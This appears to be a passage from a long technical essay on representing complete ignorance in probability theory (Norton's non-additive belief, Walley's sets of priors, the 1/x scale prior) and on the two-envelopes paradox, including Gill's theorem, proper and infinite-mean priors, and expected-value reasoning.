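These principles lead to contradictions if beliefs are probabilities. In an example from Keynes, a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and you have no idea which. Indifference gives France a probability of 1/3, but if you list the possibilities as France and the British Isles, it gives France 1/2.

You might reply that one of these lists is better than the other, so Norton considers a number x about which you know only that it lies between 0 and 1. You could relabel x as 1 − x or as 1 − √(2x − x²), and applying either relabeling twice returns the original x. The first requires the probability that x is below 0.2 to equal the probability that x is above 0.8. The second requires that same probability to equal the probability that x is above 0.4. So the probability that x is between 0.4 and 0.8 must be zero. Repeating the argument with numbers other than 0.2 shows that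 the probability is zero in the rest of the range too.

Jaynes admitted in 1973 that a problem can leave so much unspecified that no distribution satisfies every invariance. He later dismissed complete ignorance as too vague to analyze, which Norton considers circular. Norton keeps the principles and gives up the sum rule. In his account, degrees of belief have to be comparable but don't have to be numbers, and you can't believe a proposition more than something it implies.

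Suppose you are about to receive a coded message about X, and there are two code books. Any code number that stands for a proposition in one book stands for its negation in the other. If you are completely ignorant, learning that the sender used the other book shouldn't change how strongly you believe the message. You must therefore believe every proposition as much as its negation.

Let C be "X lies between 1 and 10" and D be "X lies between 1 and 100". C implies D, so you believe C at most as much as D. "Not D" implies "not C", so you believe "not D" at most as much as "not C". If you are ignorant about X, you believe C and D each as much as its negation, so you also believe D at most as much as C. You must therefore believe C and D equally. Norton extends this to every proposition that could be true or false, and calls the shared value I.

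No additive weights can match this, whether their total is finite or infinite. "X is at most 10", "X is above 10 but at most 100" and "X is at most 100" all have the value I. If values add, I = I + I, so I is zero or infinite. If I is zero, "X is at most 10" and "X is above 10" both have zero weight, so the certainty that one of them is true does too. If I is infinite, complete ignorance and certainty have the same weight. The argument uses only finite sums, so giving up countable additivity doesn't help.

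The 1/x prior gives C a weight of ln 10 and D twice that, ln 100. On Norton's view, ignorance doesn't support that ranking, and he would accept such a prior as "at best a 'partial ignorance prior'". The finitely additive prior treats C and D alike, since both have probability zero, but it is hardly neutral because it makes their negations certain.

Equal belief in C and D looks odd if you imagine a ticket on each that pays $10 if the claim is true, because anyone would prefer the ticket on D. Norton's state allows this, since you can prefer D's ticket simply because it pays whenever C's does. But his state doesn't help you choose between $10 if X lies between 1 and 10 and $20 if X lies between 1,000 and 10,000. Norton also accepts that his state resists Bayesian updating, although he thinks it is useful for reasoning about indeterministic physical systems.

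### A set of priors instead of one

In a 1991 book, the statistician Peter Walley developed a theory in which a set of probability distributions represents a person's beliefs. An event's *lower* and *upper probability* are the lowest and highest probabilities that the set gives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the advantage with two coins, one that you know is fair and one that you know nothing about. A single prior might give heads a probability of 1/2 for both coins, while a set can give exactly 1/2 for the fair coin and everything from 0 to 1 for the other.

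Ignorance of scale can be represented by the set of all truncated 1/x priors. The probability that X is below $1 is 1 under a prior whose upper limit is below $1, 0 under a prior whose lower limit is above $1, and takes every value in between under the other priors. Switching from dollars to cents multiplies both limits of each prior by 100, which gives another prior in the set. Any change of unit therefore leaves the set the same, although it changes every prior in it.

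Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, separates these two demands. If you *know* that two descriptions are equivalent, each prior in your set should be unchanged when you switch between them. If you merely have no reason to distinguish them, only the set as a whole needs to be unchanged. The proof that no proper prior is scale-invariant shows only that proper priors cannot meet the stronger demand.

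Many of these priors can lead to similar posteriors once there are data. If you see 20 events in 10 days, every prior for the daily rate with a lower limit under 0.5 and an upper limit over 5 gives a posterior mean of about 2. But the set also includes the 1/x prior truncated at 5 and 6, which keeps the rate between 5 and 6 whatever you see, and others that keep it below 1. Over the whole set, the posterior probability that the rate is below 1 therefore still ranges from 0 to 1.

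### Why complete ignorance cannot learn

There is an argument that complete ignorance requires the largest possible set of priors, the one that contains every prior. Walley proposed that ignorance should satisfy a symmetry principle, much like indifference, and an *embedding principle*, which says that your belief in an event shouldn't depend on how you list the alternatives. In Keynes's example, a single prior fails to satisfy both. Walley proved that only the *vacuous* model satisfies both coherently, as Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues explain in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009). This model gives every uncertain event a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1.

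This resembles Norton's single value I, but the set keeps more information. Every prior in the set gives D at least as much probability as C, so the set ranks the tickets correctly. Norton isn't satisfied with sets of priors, partly because their values no longer obey the sum rule when every proposition is swapped with its negation.

The vacuous model is flawed because no evidence changes it. Suppose the data are 1,000 times more probable if X is above $100 than if it isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 1,000, so a prior probability of about 0.001% becomes a posterior of 1%. Every other posterior probability also comes from some prior, and the set contains every prior, so the bounds remain 0 and 1.

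Walley accepted this, calling complete ignorance a "rather trivial state of uncertainty". Bradley thinks it is the correct result. The set includes the priors of people who expect tails because a coin has just landed heads, and if you can't rule those out, you have no basis for learning from experience.

Another response is to change the updating rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions proposals to discard priors that gave the data an extremely low probability. For example, a prior that kept the daily rate between 100 and 100,000 gave 20 events in 10 days a probability below 10⁻³⁹⁰. But someone has to choose the probability below which a prior is discarded.

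*Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) replaces ordinary probability with *possibility*. The possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the possibilities of A and B, not their sum, so A, B and "A or B" can all have the same value.

For the thing that is t years old and has an unknown total lifetime T, the possibility of each T could be defined as t/T, which is the probability of finding the thing at age t or younger if its lifetime is T. The possibility of a range is the highest possibility of any value in it. The possibility that T is more than 10t is then 1/10, and the possibility that it isn't is 1, so you can say only that the probability of such a long lifetime is between 0 and 10%. This bound requires no prior, but it is less informative than the 1/T prior, which gives a probability of exactly 10%.

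*Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) calls it "completely unrealistic" to think that data can take you from complete ignorance to a posterior that is both precise and reliable. That seems too strong for lifetimes. A random moment has a 10% chance of falling in the first tenth of a lifetime, however long the lifetime is, so the 10% is both precise and, in that sense, reliable.

### Near-ignorance

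Walley's own solution was *near-ignorance*, a set of priors that is vacuous about some questions but not all. For the unknown coin, you can treat each prior as a number of imaginary earlier tosses. Let the imaginary share of heads be anything between 0 and 1, but allow at most s imaginary tosses. After h heads in n real tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss lies between

h/(n + s) and (h + s)/(n + s).

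With s = 2 and 8 heads in 10 tosses, this range is 67% to 83%. Bradley shows that without a cap on s, the range wouldn't narrow with more data, even though every prior in the set responds to data. Some priors would carry as much weight as a trillion tosses, so the data would hardly change them.

*Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* (Pericchi, 1998) describes a set of priors that works for scale if you apply it to ln x. With one choice of spread, each prior's density rises in proportion to x up to its median m, then falls as 1/x³. The set contains one such prior for every positive m, so the median of X could be any positive number. Changing the unit changes only m, so the set is scale-invariant.

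Suppose you weigh something at 100 grams, and the error in ln x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is an error of roughly 10% in x. The posterior medians all lie between 98 and 102 grams, and the 1/x prior gives 100. Learning is possible because these priors are never zero and never rise or fall too steeply, so a precise measurement outweighs any of them.

Walley (1997), in *A Bounded Derivative Model for Prior Ignorance about a Real‐valued Parameter*, generalizes this by including every continuous density whose logarithm has a slope within fixed bounds. Applied to ln x with a bound of 2, his set gives the same range of medians. It excludes all the truncated priors because their densities drop abruptly to zero.

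The bound has no unit, so it avoids the problem of choosing limits in dollars or cents. But you can't determine its value from ignorance alone. Pericchi concedes that such sets still need some judgment from the user, and *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* raises the worry that ways of escaping the failure to learn go beyond the evidence. Bradley answers that the cap on stubborn priors reflects how cautious a person is, and that rationality needn't settle how cautious to be.

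The improper prior also serves as a standard for these sets. Benavoli and Zaffalon (2011), in *A discussion on learning and prior ignorance for sets of priors*, require that, as data accumulate, a near-ignorance set should approach the answers given by a flat improper prior. A flat prior on ln x is the 1/x prior on x. However, their own set for bell-curve errors isn't scale-invariant. It requires priors centered far from zero to be wide, and zero on the log scale corresponds to one unit of x, so the set changes when x is measured in cents instead of dollars.

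Near-ignorance can also be fragile. Piatti and colleagues show that for the coin, learning stops again if there is any chance, however small, of misrecording a toss. Some priors in the set make it almost certain that the coin never lands heads, so under them every recorded head is probably a mistake. Benavoli and Zaffalon prove that their sets avoid this problem only if the average observation could be any real number. A reading of ln x with bell-curve errors meets this condition, but a count of events doesn't. If the counts may be wrong, the lower bound on the average rate stays at zero however many events you record.

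### What to do with the envelope

Suppose the ignorant Bayesian uses Pericchi's set for X, the smaller amount. Before she opens her envelope, every prior gives a probability of 1/2 that hers is the smaller amount. If she finds $50, that probability becomes 80% under the priors with m above $50, 20% under those with m below $25, and something in between under the rest. The expected value of the other envelope is therefore between $40 and $85, depending on the prior. The probability ranges from 20% to 80% whatever amount she finds.

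This widening is called *dilation*. The philosopher Roger White objects that if you know your belief will be spread out whatever you learn, it should be spread out already. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that each prior in the set is consistent with its own future probabilities, and that different observations lead to different sets, even when their ranges match. Because each prior is proper, the ignorant Bayesian also avoids the pair of losing bets that the finitely additive prior led to.

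She also has no reason to swap forever, because even odds are only one of the possibilities in her set, but she has no reason to keep her envelope either. Adam Elga, another philosopher, argued that this kind of indecision can lead someone to pass up a guaranteed profit. She might be offered a bet that wins $15 if X is above $100 and loses $10 otherwise, followed by one that wins $15 if X is *not* above $100 and loses $10 if it is. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. If the probability that X is above $100 could be anything from 0 to 1, she has no clear reason to accept either bet by itself, and may refuse both.

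Elga concluded that rational beliefs must be precise, but later acknowledged that some decision rules for sets of priors forbid refusing both bets. Someone who knows that both bets are coming can also compare taking both with taking neither. That doesn't help with a single choice, such as whether to swap.

### Ignorance of units and ignorance of everything

A defender of 1/x can reply that Norton demands too much. He wants beliefs to stay the same under every relabeling, while the ignorant Bayesian claimed only that no unit was special. The usual examples against flat priors, such as replacing x with 1/x or x², don't work against the 1/x prior. A counterexample requires something like replacing x with −ln(1 − e^(−x)), which nobody uses to measure money. Like 1/x, this replacement gives back x when applied twice. It turns the range from 1 to 2 into the range from about 0.15 to 0.46, whose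 weight under 1/x is 1.15 instead of 0.69.

Norton objected that a change of units isn't a perfect symmetry. But he allows a shift along the number line to be built from two steps that each undo themselves when repeated, and rescaling can be built the same way. Replacing x with 1/x and then dividing c by the result gives cx. So if you know nothing except that X is positive, his principle supports scale invariance. It supports invariance under replacing x with −ln(1 − e^(−x)) just as strongly, so someone who derives the prior 1/x from complete ignorance has no reason to require the first invariance and not the second.

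To require that her prior be unchanged only by changes of unit, she needs to know something about the quantity that makes those changes special. A physicist estimating an unknown time constant may have such knowledge. The envelope player knows that dollars and cents are conventions, but she can't infer from this that whoever filled the envelopes was as likely to use amounts around a cent as amounts around a million dollars. By Bradley's distinction, she should only require her set of priors as a whole to be unchanged, and a set of proper priors can meet that requirement.

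## Does the trouble go away when the prior is made proper?

An obvious possible cause of the two-envelopes paradox is that the prior 1/x has an infinite total. Storkey's *Money Trouble* calls the puzzle "a great lesson in the pitfalls of using improper priors" without careful limits. If the infinite total is the cause, a proper prior close to 1/x should avoid the paradox.

### What the amount gives away

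If the smaller amount X has a 1/x prior truncated to the range from ε to M, you can tell which envelope you have only when the amount A in yours is below 2ε or above M. The probability of this is ln 2 / ln(M/ε). With limits of $1 and $1 million, it is 5.0%, split equally between the two ranges. Raising the upper limit to $1 trillion reduces it to 2.5%.

*The two envelopes probability paradox* reports a simulation of a million games with much tighter limits, 1 and 100. With these limits, there is a 15% probability that A falls in the bottom or top range, where it reveals which envelope holds more. On average, the other envelope held 2A in the bottom range, 5A/4 in the middle and A/2 in the top range.

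Michael Clark and Nicholas Shackel, in an article also called *The Two-Envelope Paradox*, describe the argument for swapping as "manifestly fallacious" if there is an upper limit on the money. They are right about step 6 as written. But with limits of $1 and $1 million, that step is false only 5% of the time, so the upper limit does little to explain why the other 95% of cases seem to favor swapping.

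You can also measure how informative A is by how often you can guess correctly, after seeing it, whether yours is the smaller or the larger amount. With the limits at $1 and $1 million, the best possible strategy is right 52.5% of the time. Raising the upper limit to $1 trillion lowers this to 51.3%.

### Nearly even odds require X and 2X to be nearly alike

Gill's Theorem 3 covers every way of approaching even odds with proper priors, including truncation. By the theorem, for any sequence of proper priors for X, A becomes nearly independent of whether it is the smaller amount exactly when the distributions of X and 2X become nearly the same.

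"Nearly independent" means that, for any fixed margin, the probability of finding an amount that moves your chance of holding the smaller one away from 1/2 by more than that margin tends to zero. The difference between the two distributions is their *total variation distance* d, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event.

The proof is short. Let A be the amount you find, and let s(a) be the probability that it is the smaller amount, given that A = a. Because your pick is fair, the probability that A is in some set E *and* is the smaller amount is half of P(X in E), and the probability that A is in E and is the larger amount is half of P(2X in E). So P(X in E) − P(2X in E) is twice the difference between these two probabilities.

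To make the gap as large as possible, let E contain exactly the amounts for which s(a) is above 1/2. Overall you hold the smaller amount half the time, so the excesses of s above 1/2 must balance the shortfalls below it. Adding them up gives

d = the average of |2s(A) − 1|.

The quantity being averaged is 0 when the odds are even and 1 when the amount determines the answer. If the odds are nearly even for nearly every amount you might find, the average is close to zero, and so is d. Conversely, the average can be close to zero only if nearly all the values are, because they lie between 0 and 1. Gill proves the first direction with a chain of inequalities and leaves the second to the reader.

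The equation also implies that the best guess about your envelope is right with probability 1/2 + d/2. For the truncated 1/x prior, |2s − 1| is 1 in the revealing ranges and 0 elsewhere, so d is the probability of those ranges, 5.0% or 2.5%.

### The quantiles spread apart

Gill draws a corollary about how widely such a prior must spread its probability. If d tends to zero, no single doubling, such as the range from $8 to $16, can keep a fixed share. To see why, choose any amount a. Then

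P(a ≤ X < 2a) = P(X < 2a) − P(X < a) = P(X < 2a) − P(2X < 2a).

The right-hand side is the difference between the probabilities that X and 2X give to the same event, being less than 2a, so it can't exceed d. If d is 5%, every doubling has a probability of at most 5%. Gill argues instead that neighboring doublings must have nearly equal probabilities, so if one had a large probability, many of its neighbors would too, and the total would exceed one.

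His second corollary concerns quantiles. At least half of the probability lies between the lower and upper quartiles. If each doubling holds at most 5% of the probability, at least ten are needed to cover that half, so the upper quartile is at least 2⁹ = 512 times the lower one. If d is 1%, it takes fifty doublings, and the ratio is at least 2⁴⁹, or about 560 trillion. Someone with a lower quartile of one cent would then have an upper quartile of more than $5 trillion. As d tends to zero, the ratio between any two quantiles grows without limit.

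Someone with fairly ordinary beliefs could be within 5% of complete indifference about which envelope they hold, since plenty of people would put the quartiles of an unexplained sum of money a factor of a thousand apart. They couldn't be within 1%, at least for money.

The result holds for the logarithm of X, because as the ratio between quantiles grows, so does the distance between their logarithms. Gill words the corollary as if it were about X itself, but that version fails for priors that concentrate near zero. For example, Bioche and Druilhet show that proper priors with density proportional to x^(c−1) e^(−cx) approach 1/x as c falls to zero, although their mean is always 1. For c = 0.01, d is under 0.7%, and the quartiles are about 4 × 10⁻⁵⁹ and 2 × 10⁻¹¹. They are less than a billionth apart, even though their ratio is more than 10⁴⁷.

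### A flat prior stays informative

Storkey, like Neath and Farrar, thinks that step 6 requires a flat prior for X. That is wrong for a density, and the error becomes obvious once the flat prior is given finite limits.

Suppose the smaller amount, X, has a flat prior between 1 and N, where N is large. If you find an amount between 2 and N, it is the smaller with probability 2/3. In *The Two-Envelope Paradox*, Chalmers points out that the odds must favor the smaller amount in this range to make up for the high amounts that can only be the larger. The probability of finding an amount between 2 and N is close to 3/4, and 2/3 of 3/4 is 1/2, the overall probability of finding the smaller amount. In nearly all the remaining quarter of cases, the amount you find is above N and must be the larger.

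That quarter does not shrink as N grows. *The two envelopes probability paradox* points out that if you set the limit to infinity, you overlook this region and the losses from swapping there, which restore the symmetry between the envelopes. For amounts below N, the flat prior makes swapping look even better than 1/x does, because you probably hold the smaller amount, and the other envelope holds 3A/2 on average.

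The distance d is the average of |2s − 1|, which is (3/4)(1/3) + (1/4)(1) = 1/2. About half the probability for X is also in the top doubling, from N/2 to N, so this prior puts as much probability in one doubling as d allows. Gill uses the same example but wrongly gives the distance as 3/4. He also says that the first corollary's conclusion still holds, but it fails because the top doubling keeps about half the probability however large N is.

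| Prior for X | d | Best guess is right | Lower quartile | Upper quartile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/x from 1 to 10⁶ | 5.0% | 52.5% | 32 | 32,000 | 1,000 |
| 1/x from 1 to 10¹² | 2.5% | 51.3% | 1,000 | 10⁹ | 10⁶ |
| Flat from 1 to 10⁶ | 50% | 75% | 250,000 | 750,000 | 3 |
| Flat from 1 to 10¹² | 50% | 75% | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 7.5 × 10¹¹ | 3 |

Both kinds of prior approach an improper one as the upper limit rises, but only the 1/x prior approaches even odds. So step 6 becomes nearly true only if the prior, besides having an infinite total in the limit, spreads its probability over more and more factors of two. The flat prior never spreads out this way, however large its range in dollars.

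### Is the infinite total to blame?

Gill concludes that the trouble remains when the prior is proper. If the person making the argument meant only that she knows *almost* nothing about X, he writes, "we could not fault steps 6 and 7". Her prior is then proper and her arithmetic is right for nearly every amount she might find, but the conclusion is still absurd. Gill therefore places the mistake later, in step 8, which moves from a higher expected value to a reason for swapping.

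Ackermans reaches a compatible conclusion in a different way. He formalizes the argument in several ways and finds three kinds of error, none of which is impropriety: a formal mistake such as equivocation, a neglected uncertainty about the unit of measurement, and an invalid decision rule. Because he uses ordinary probability functions throughout, his analysis shows that a puzzle can arise without an improper prior, but it could not have revealed a fault in one.

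There is a good reply to Gill on behalf of those who blame the prior. The limits ε and M are beliefs about scale, and a person who has them isn't ignorant of it. Doubling just happens to be too small a change to reveal them. For the truncated 1/x prior, the distance between the distributions of X and cX is

ln c / ln(M/ε), for c between 1 and M/ε,

and it is 1 for any larger c. With limits of $1 and $1 million, this gives 5% for doubling, 33% for a factor of 100, and 100% for a factor of a million. So if this player claims to have nearly the same beliefs about the number of dollars as about the number of cents, she is wrong by a third.

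The same thing happens in the game itself. Suppose one envelope holds a million times as much as the other, and the player keeps her prior for X. The smaller amount is then between $1 and $1 million and the larger is between $1 million and $1 trillion, so she can always tell which envelope she has by opening it. Step 7 still implies that, whatever amount she finds, the other envelope holds about half a million times as much on average, which nobody with her beliefs would be tempted to accept.

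Every proper prior has this weakness. It puts 99% of its probability between some two limits, and a ratio larger than the ratio of those limits makes the amount almost completely revealing. For any given ratio, you can find a proper prior that makes the odds as close to even as you like, but no proper prior does this for all ratios at once, as the 1/x prior does. Jaynes's complaint that finite additivity reverses the order in which limits should be taken also applies to anyone who infers that one proper prior can work for all ratios because a suitable one exists for each.

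*The two envelopes probability paradox* adds that any hint about the scale of the amounts gives the player an advantage. For example, she might know that a television show has never given away more than $1,000, or that nobody will write a check as large as the GDP of the United States.

The division of money into dollars and cents matters a great deal to step 6, although Chalmers sets it aside as a distraction. If X is a whole number of cents, then 2X is even, so an odd number of cents must be the smaller amount. Suppose each whole number n of cents has a weight of 1/n, up to some large limit. You then find an odd number about a quarter of the time. If you find an even number A below the limit, it is twice as likely to be the larger amount as the smaller, because A/2 has twice the weight of A. The other envelope then holds (1/3)(2A) + (2/3)(A/2) = A on average, so there is no reason to swap.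 Raising the limit doesn't bring the odds closer to even. To get nearly even odds with whole cents, you would need a peculiar prior that almost always made X even, such as one confined to powers of two.

The odds can be made exactly even without an improper prior, but only by changing the game. In a variant from *The two envelopes probability paradox*, a computer offers you two hidden amounts. Once you pick one, the program replaces your amount with $10 and the other with $20 or $5, depending on whether the other was originally the larger or the smaller. You learn nothing from seeing $10, so the other amount is worth $12.50 on average and you should swap. There is no paradox, because the program treats the amount you picked differently from the other, so the same reasoning wouldn't justify swapping back. The odds are even because the program erases the original scale, an effect no proper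 prior for the original game can reproduce.

So making the prior proper doesn't remove the paradox for envelopes that differ by a factor of two, and Gill is right about that. But the player who remains puzzled still has beliefs about scale, even if they range widely. Her puzzle is a reason to look closely at step 8, but it doesn't support the claim that 1/x describes someone who knows nothing at all.

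### Gill's conjecture

Gill wants to describe all the proper priors that come close to even odds. To do this, he splits log₂ X into its whole and fractional parts. If X is $12, log₂ X is about 3.58. The whole part, 3, shows that X is in the doubling from $8 to $16, and the fractional part gives its position within that doubling.

The improper priors that give exactly even odds repeat one pattern of weights in every doubling. Under these priors, the whole part of log₂ X is uniform over all the integers and independent of the fractional part. Gill conjectures an approximate version, in which A is asymptotically independent of whether it is the smaller amount if and only if the whole and fractional parts of log₂ X are asymptotically independent and the whole part is asymptotically uniform over the integers.

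He calls the conjecture "ill-posed" as it stands. No probability distribution is uniform over all the integers, so the whole part has nothing to converge to. He says one would first have to extend the theory of limits to include improper priors, and suggests studying more examples.

The q-vague convergence of Bioche and Druilhet compares the shapes of priors on bounded ranges and ignores constant factors. Q-vague convergence to a prior that doubling leaves unchanged is neither necessary nor sufficient for the odds to approach evenness, so it can't supply the missing definition, although it looks like a natural candidate.

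One sequence of proper priors puts half the probability on a 1/x prior truncated at 1/n and n, and the other half on the single amount eⁿ. As n grows, eⁿ eventually exceeds any fixed bound, so the priors converge q-vaguely to 1/x. Yet for every n, half the time you find either eⁿ or 2eⁿ and know whether you have the smaller or the larger amount.

For the other direction, let ln X follow a normal distribution with mean n and variance n. Bioche and Druilhet show that, as n grows, these distributions converge to a density that rises exponentially in ln X, which is the flat prior for X. The odds that yours is the smaller amount approach even because the distribution keeps widening, whereas the limiting prior would make them 2 to 1. For n = 10,000, the distance d is only 0.3%. Bioche and Druilhet also show that Poisson distributions, which describe counts of random events, have no q-vague limit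 as their mean grows. If log₂ X has such a distribution, d still tends to zero.

The definition fails because it is based on fixed ranges of amounts, whose probability tends to zero. In the bell-curve example with n = 10,000, amounts near $1 are 100 standard deviations below the average, so the shape of the prior there doesn't affect what a player is likely to find.

The conjecture also fails if its terms have their usual meaning. Let K be a whole number from −100 to 100, with all values equally likely. Let X be 2^K if K is negative and √2 × 2^K otherwise. The odds are even except at four amounts, two at the ends of the range and two where the pattern changes. These four have a total probability of 1.0%, which can be made as small as you like by widening the range of K. The whole part of log₂ X is K, which is uniformly distributed. But the fractional part is 0 when K is negative and 1/2 otherwise,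 so the two parts are far from independent.

This makes the "only if" half of the conjecture false on the ordinary reading of independence. The "if" half still holds if "asymptotically uniform" means that adding one to the whole part hardly changes its distribution. Doubling X adds one to the whole part and doesn't change the fractional part, so if the two parts are nearly independent, doubling hardly changes X's distribution either.

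These examples suggest that the pattern has to repeat only locally, around the amounts that are probable. You could test for this by drawing an amount from the prior and checking whether doubling leaves the prior nearly unchanged over a range of fixed width around that amount on the log scale. This test gives the right answer in every case above. The bell curves, the Poisson distributions and the prior with two patterns pass it almost all the time, while the prior with a lump at eⁿ fails it half the time. A proof that the test always agrees with Theorem 3 would give Gill the statement he was looking for. That statement would not single out 1/x, however, because the bell curves pass the test even though their q-vague limit is the flat prior.

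## Is it expected value that fails?

Gill thinks that when a player knows almost nothing about the amounts, the error is in step 8, which concludes that she should swap because the other envelope has a higher expected value. He accepts that its expected value is higher for nearly every amount she might find, so he has to explain why expected value shouldn't guide her choice.

### When the mean is far above the likely amounts

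Gill relies on a third corollary of his Theorem 3. As proper priors approach even odds, X becomes almost certain to be smaller than any fixed fraction of its expected value, such as a millionth.

Let q be the 90% quantile of X and r the 95% quantile. The proof uses the fact that, for such priors, the ratio of r to q grows without limit as the odds approach evenness. X has at least a 5% chance of being r or more, so its expected value is at least 0.05r. Once r is more than 2,000 times q, the expected value is more than 100q, so X has at least a 90% chance of being less than a hundredth of its expected value. Using higher quantiles brings this chance as close to 100% as you like, and the same reasoning works for any fraction in place of a hundredth.

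For the 1/x prior truncated at $1 and M dollars, the median is √M and the expected value is (M − 1)/ln M:

| M | Median of X | Expected value of X | Chance that X is below its expected value | Chance that X is below 1% of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 1,000 | 72,400 | 81% | 48% |
| 10¹² | 10⁶ | 3.6 × 10¹⁰ | 88% | 71% |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 10⁵⁰ | 4.3 × 10⁹⁷ | 97.6% | 95.6% |

Gill argues that expected values interest us because they approximate long-run averages. If X is nearly always far below its expected value, the average over many games will probably be far below it too, and nobody lives long enough for the average to catch up.

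For the truncated 1/x prior, though, the average approaches the expected value quite fast. The standard deviation of X is about √(ln M/2 − 1) times its expected value, or 2.4 times for a limit of a million dollars and only 10.7 times for a limit of a googol. The average is typically within 10% of the expected value after about 600 games in the first case and 11,000 in the second. By that standard, a million games would be too few only if M had more than about 8,700 digits. Gill's point works better for priors that taper off, such as one with an infinite mean, truncated so far out that a million games would hardly ever reach the limit.

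A more basic difficulty is that the corollary is about X before any envelope is opened, while a player who has found $1,000 faces an ordinary gamble. The other envelope holds $500 or $2,000 with equal probability, so by swapping she either gains $1,000 or loses $500. The enormous expected value of X does not affect this choice, and she should swap unless she is very averse to risk.

### What a player who knows the limit should do

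Suppose the limits are $1 and M = $1 million, and the player always swaps. In 97.5% of games she finds $1 million or less, and she gains about $18,600 on average by swapping. In the other 2.5% she must be holding the larger amount, and she loses about $721,000 on average. Averaged over all games, the gains and the losses each come to M/(4 ln M), or about $18,100, so they cancel exactly.

The same cancellation happens for every prior with a finite mean, as Chalmers proves in his 1994 paper *The Two-Envelope Paradox*. The two envelopes have the same expected value, and if that value is finite, the expected gain from swapping is zero.

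Expected value gives the right answer about swapping sealed envelopes if you include every case. The mistake is to treat a rule that holds for 97.5% of amounts as if it held for all of them. The exceptions are rare, but swapping loses as much in total in those cases as it gains in all the others.

A player who knows the limit can also use expected values to make money. If she swaps only when she finds a million dollars or less, she gains $18,100 per game on average, a sixth of the average amount in an envelope ($108,600).

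She needs to know the limit fairly precisely. Suppose she swaps only if she finds at most T dollars. This makes a difference on average only if T falls between the two amounts, because she then swaps the smaller amount and keeps the larger. For any T from $2 up to M, her average gain is

T/(4 ln M).

The gain per game falls steadily as the threshold rises above M, and reaches zero at 2M. If M is $1 million, the gain is only $181 per game at a threshold of $10,000 and zero at a threshold of $2 million.

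The ignorant Bayesian has no M, so under the 1/x prior every amount looks like one of the 97.5%, and she never meets an amount at which she should stop. *The two envelopes probability paradox* concludes that without some hint of scale she has no rational basis for preferring either envelope. It compares her problem to estimating the expected value of a number that someone has thought of, and argues that the question is at fault because no prior gives a sensible answer. But the two problems differ once she opens her envelope, because her prior then gives an expected value for the other envelope, 5A/4, even though it gives none for X. She needs a reason to disregard that value.

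She can't find that reason by ignoring improbable cases. If the truncated prior's limit is a googol dollars, the chance of finding more than the limit is only 0.15%. If she leaves out those cases, always swapping seems to gain a sixth of the average amount, when it really gains nothing. She would have to leave out the largest *pairs* of amounts to get the right answer, because that removes each loss together with its matching gain.

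### Proper priors with an infinite mean

If the expected amount in each envelope is finite, swapping can't be favorable at every amount. If it were, the other envelope would have a higher expected value overall, but by symmetry the two are equal. This contradiction doesn't arise if both expected values are infinite.

Broome's *The Two-Envelope Paradox* contains proper priors of this kind. In one of them, X is 2ⁿ dollars with probability 2ⁿ/3ⁿ⁺¹, for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Suppose you find $4. Then X is either $4, which had a prior probability of 4/27, or $2, which had a prior probability of 6/27. Yours is therefore the smaller amount with probability 2/5, and the other envelope is worth

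(2/5)(8) + (3/5)(2) = $4.40

on average. The odds are the same at every amount from $2 up, so the other envelope is always worth 11A/10. If you find $1, it holds $2 for certain. (A preprint of Gill's paper gives 3/5 as the probability of holding the smaller amount, but its figure of 11A/10 requires 2/5.)

A person with this prior is far from ignorant about scale. She gives X a 1/3 chance of being $1 and is 80% sure it is at most $8. Yet she has a reason to swap at every amount, just like the person with the 1/x prior.

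A range of proper priors between ordinary beliefs and the improper prior also favor swapping. Norton (1998), in *When the Sum of Our Expectations Fails Us*, multiplies the probability by a factor k at each doubling. Swapping is favorable at every amount if k is above 1/2, and the prior is proper if k is below 1. As k approaches 1, the other envelope's average value approaches 5A/4. A density between 1/x and 1/x², cut off below some positive amount, is also proper and favors swapping, and its mean is infinite. Chalmers's 1994 example is 1/x^1.5, for which the other envelope is worth about 1.12A on average, or 2A for the smallest amounts.

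So you don't need an infinite total to get the advice to swap at every amount, but you do need an infinite mean.

With Broome's prior, swapping only when you have 2ᴺ dollars or less gains an average of (1/6)(4/3)ᴺ dollars per game. That is about $3 for a threshold of $1,024 and $294,000 for a threshold of 2⁵⁰ dollars. Raising the threshold always increases the average gain, but if you remove it and always swap, you have exactly the same chance of ending up with each amount as if you had never swapped.

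Norton explains this by writing out the expected gain from always swapping as an infinite sum. For Broome's prior, it begins

1/6 − 1/6 + 2/9 − 2/9 + 8/27 − 8/27 + ...

The first term is the gain if you hold $1 and the other envelope holds $2, weighted by its probability, and the second is the loss if the amounts are reversed. If you group the terms by the pair of amounts, every group is zero. If you group them by the amount in your envelope, you get 1/6 + (2/9 − 1/6) + (8/27 − 2/9) + ..., and every group is positive. If you group them by the amount in the other envelope, every group is negative. The series has no sum, so the expected gain from swapping is undefined, and the argument for switching seems to work only because it uses one particular grouping.

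Playing many games doesn't settle the matter either. If you swap only when you find $16, your average gain in those games approaches $1.60. But if you always swap, the average doesn't converge, because an occasional huge win or loss outweighs all the earlier results combined. Norton proves that for any amount L, the average gain or loss per game is eventually more likely than not to exceed L.

He also describes a game in which both sides know the exact odds and are uncertain only about the draws. An urn starts with one white and one black marble. A player draws marbles until she gets the white one. Each time she draws a black marble, she puts it back and adds another black one. Her score is the number of draws, which is n with probability 1/(n(n + 1)). The casino gets its score the same way, and the loser pays the winner twice the square of the loser's score. Whatever the casino has scored,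 the player's expected gain is positive, even though the rules are the same for both sides.

### Preferring to swap at every amount, but not overall

Chalmers first thought it was enough to point out that both expected values are infinite, so there is no contradiction, but he later decided that this left the decision itself unexplained. In *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox* (2002), he fills each envelope separately by tossing a coin until it lands heads and putting in 2ⁿ dollars if that takes n tosses. Each envelope has an infinite expected value, but any amount you find in yours is finite, so you will wish you had the other one. Yet it would be absurd to prefer the other envelope before looking, since the same procedure filled both.

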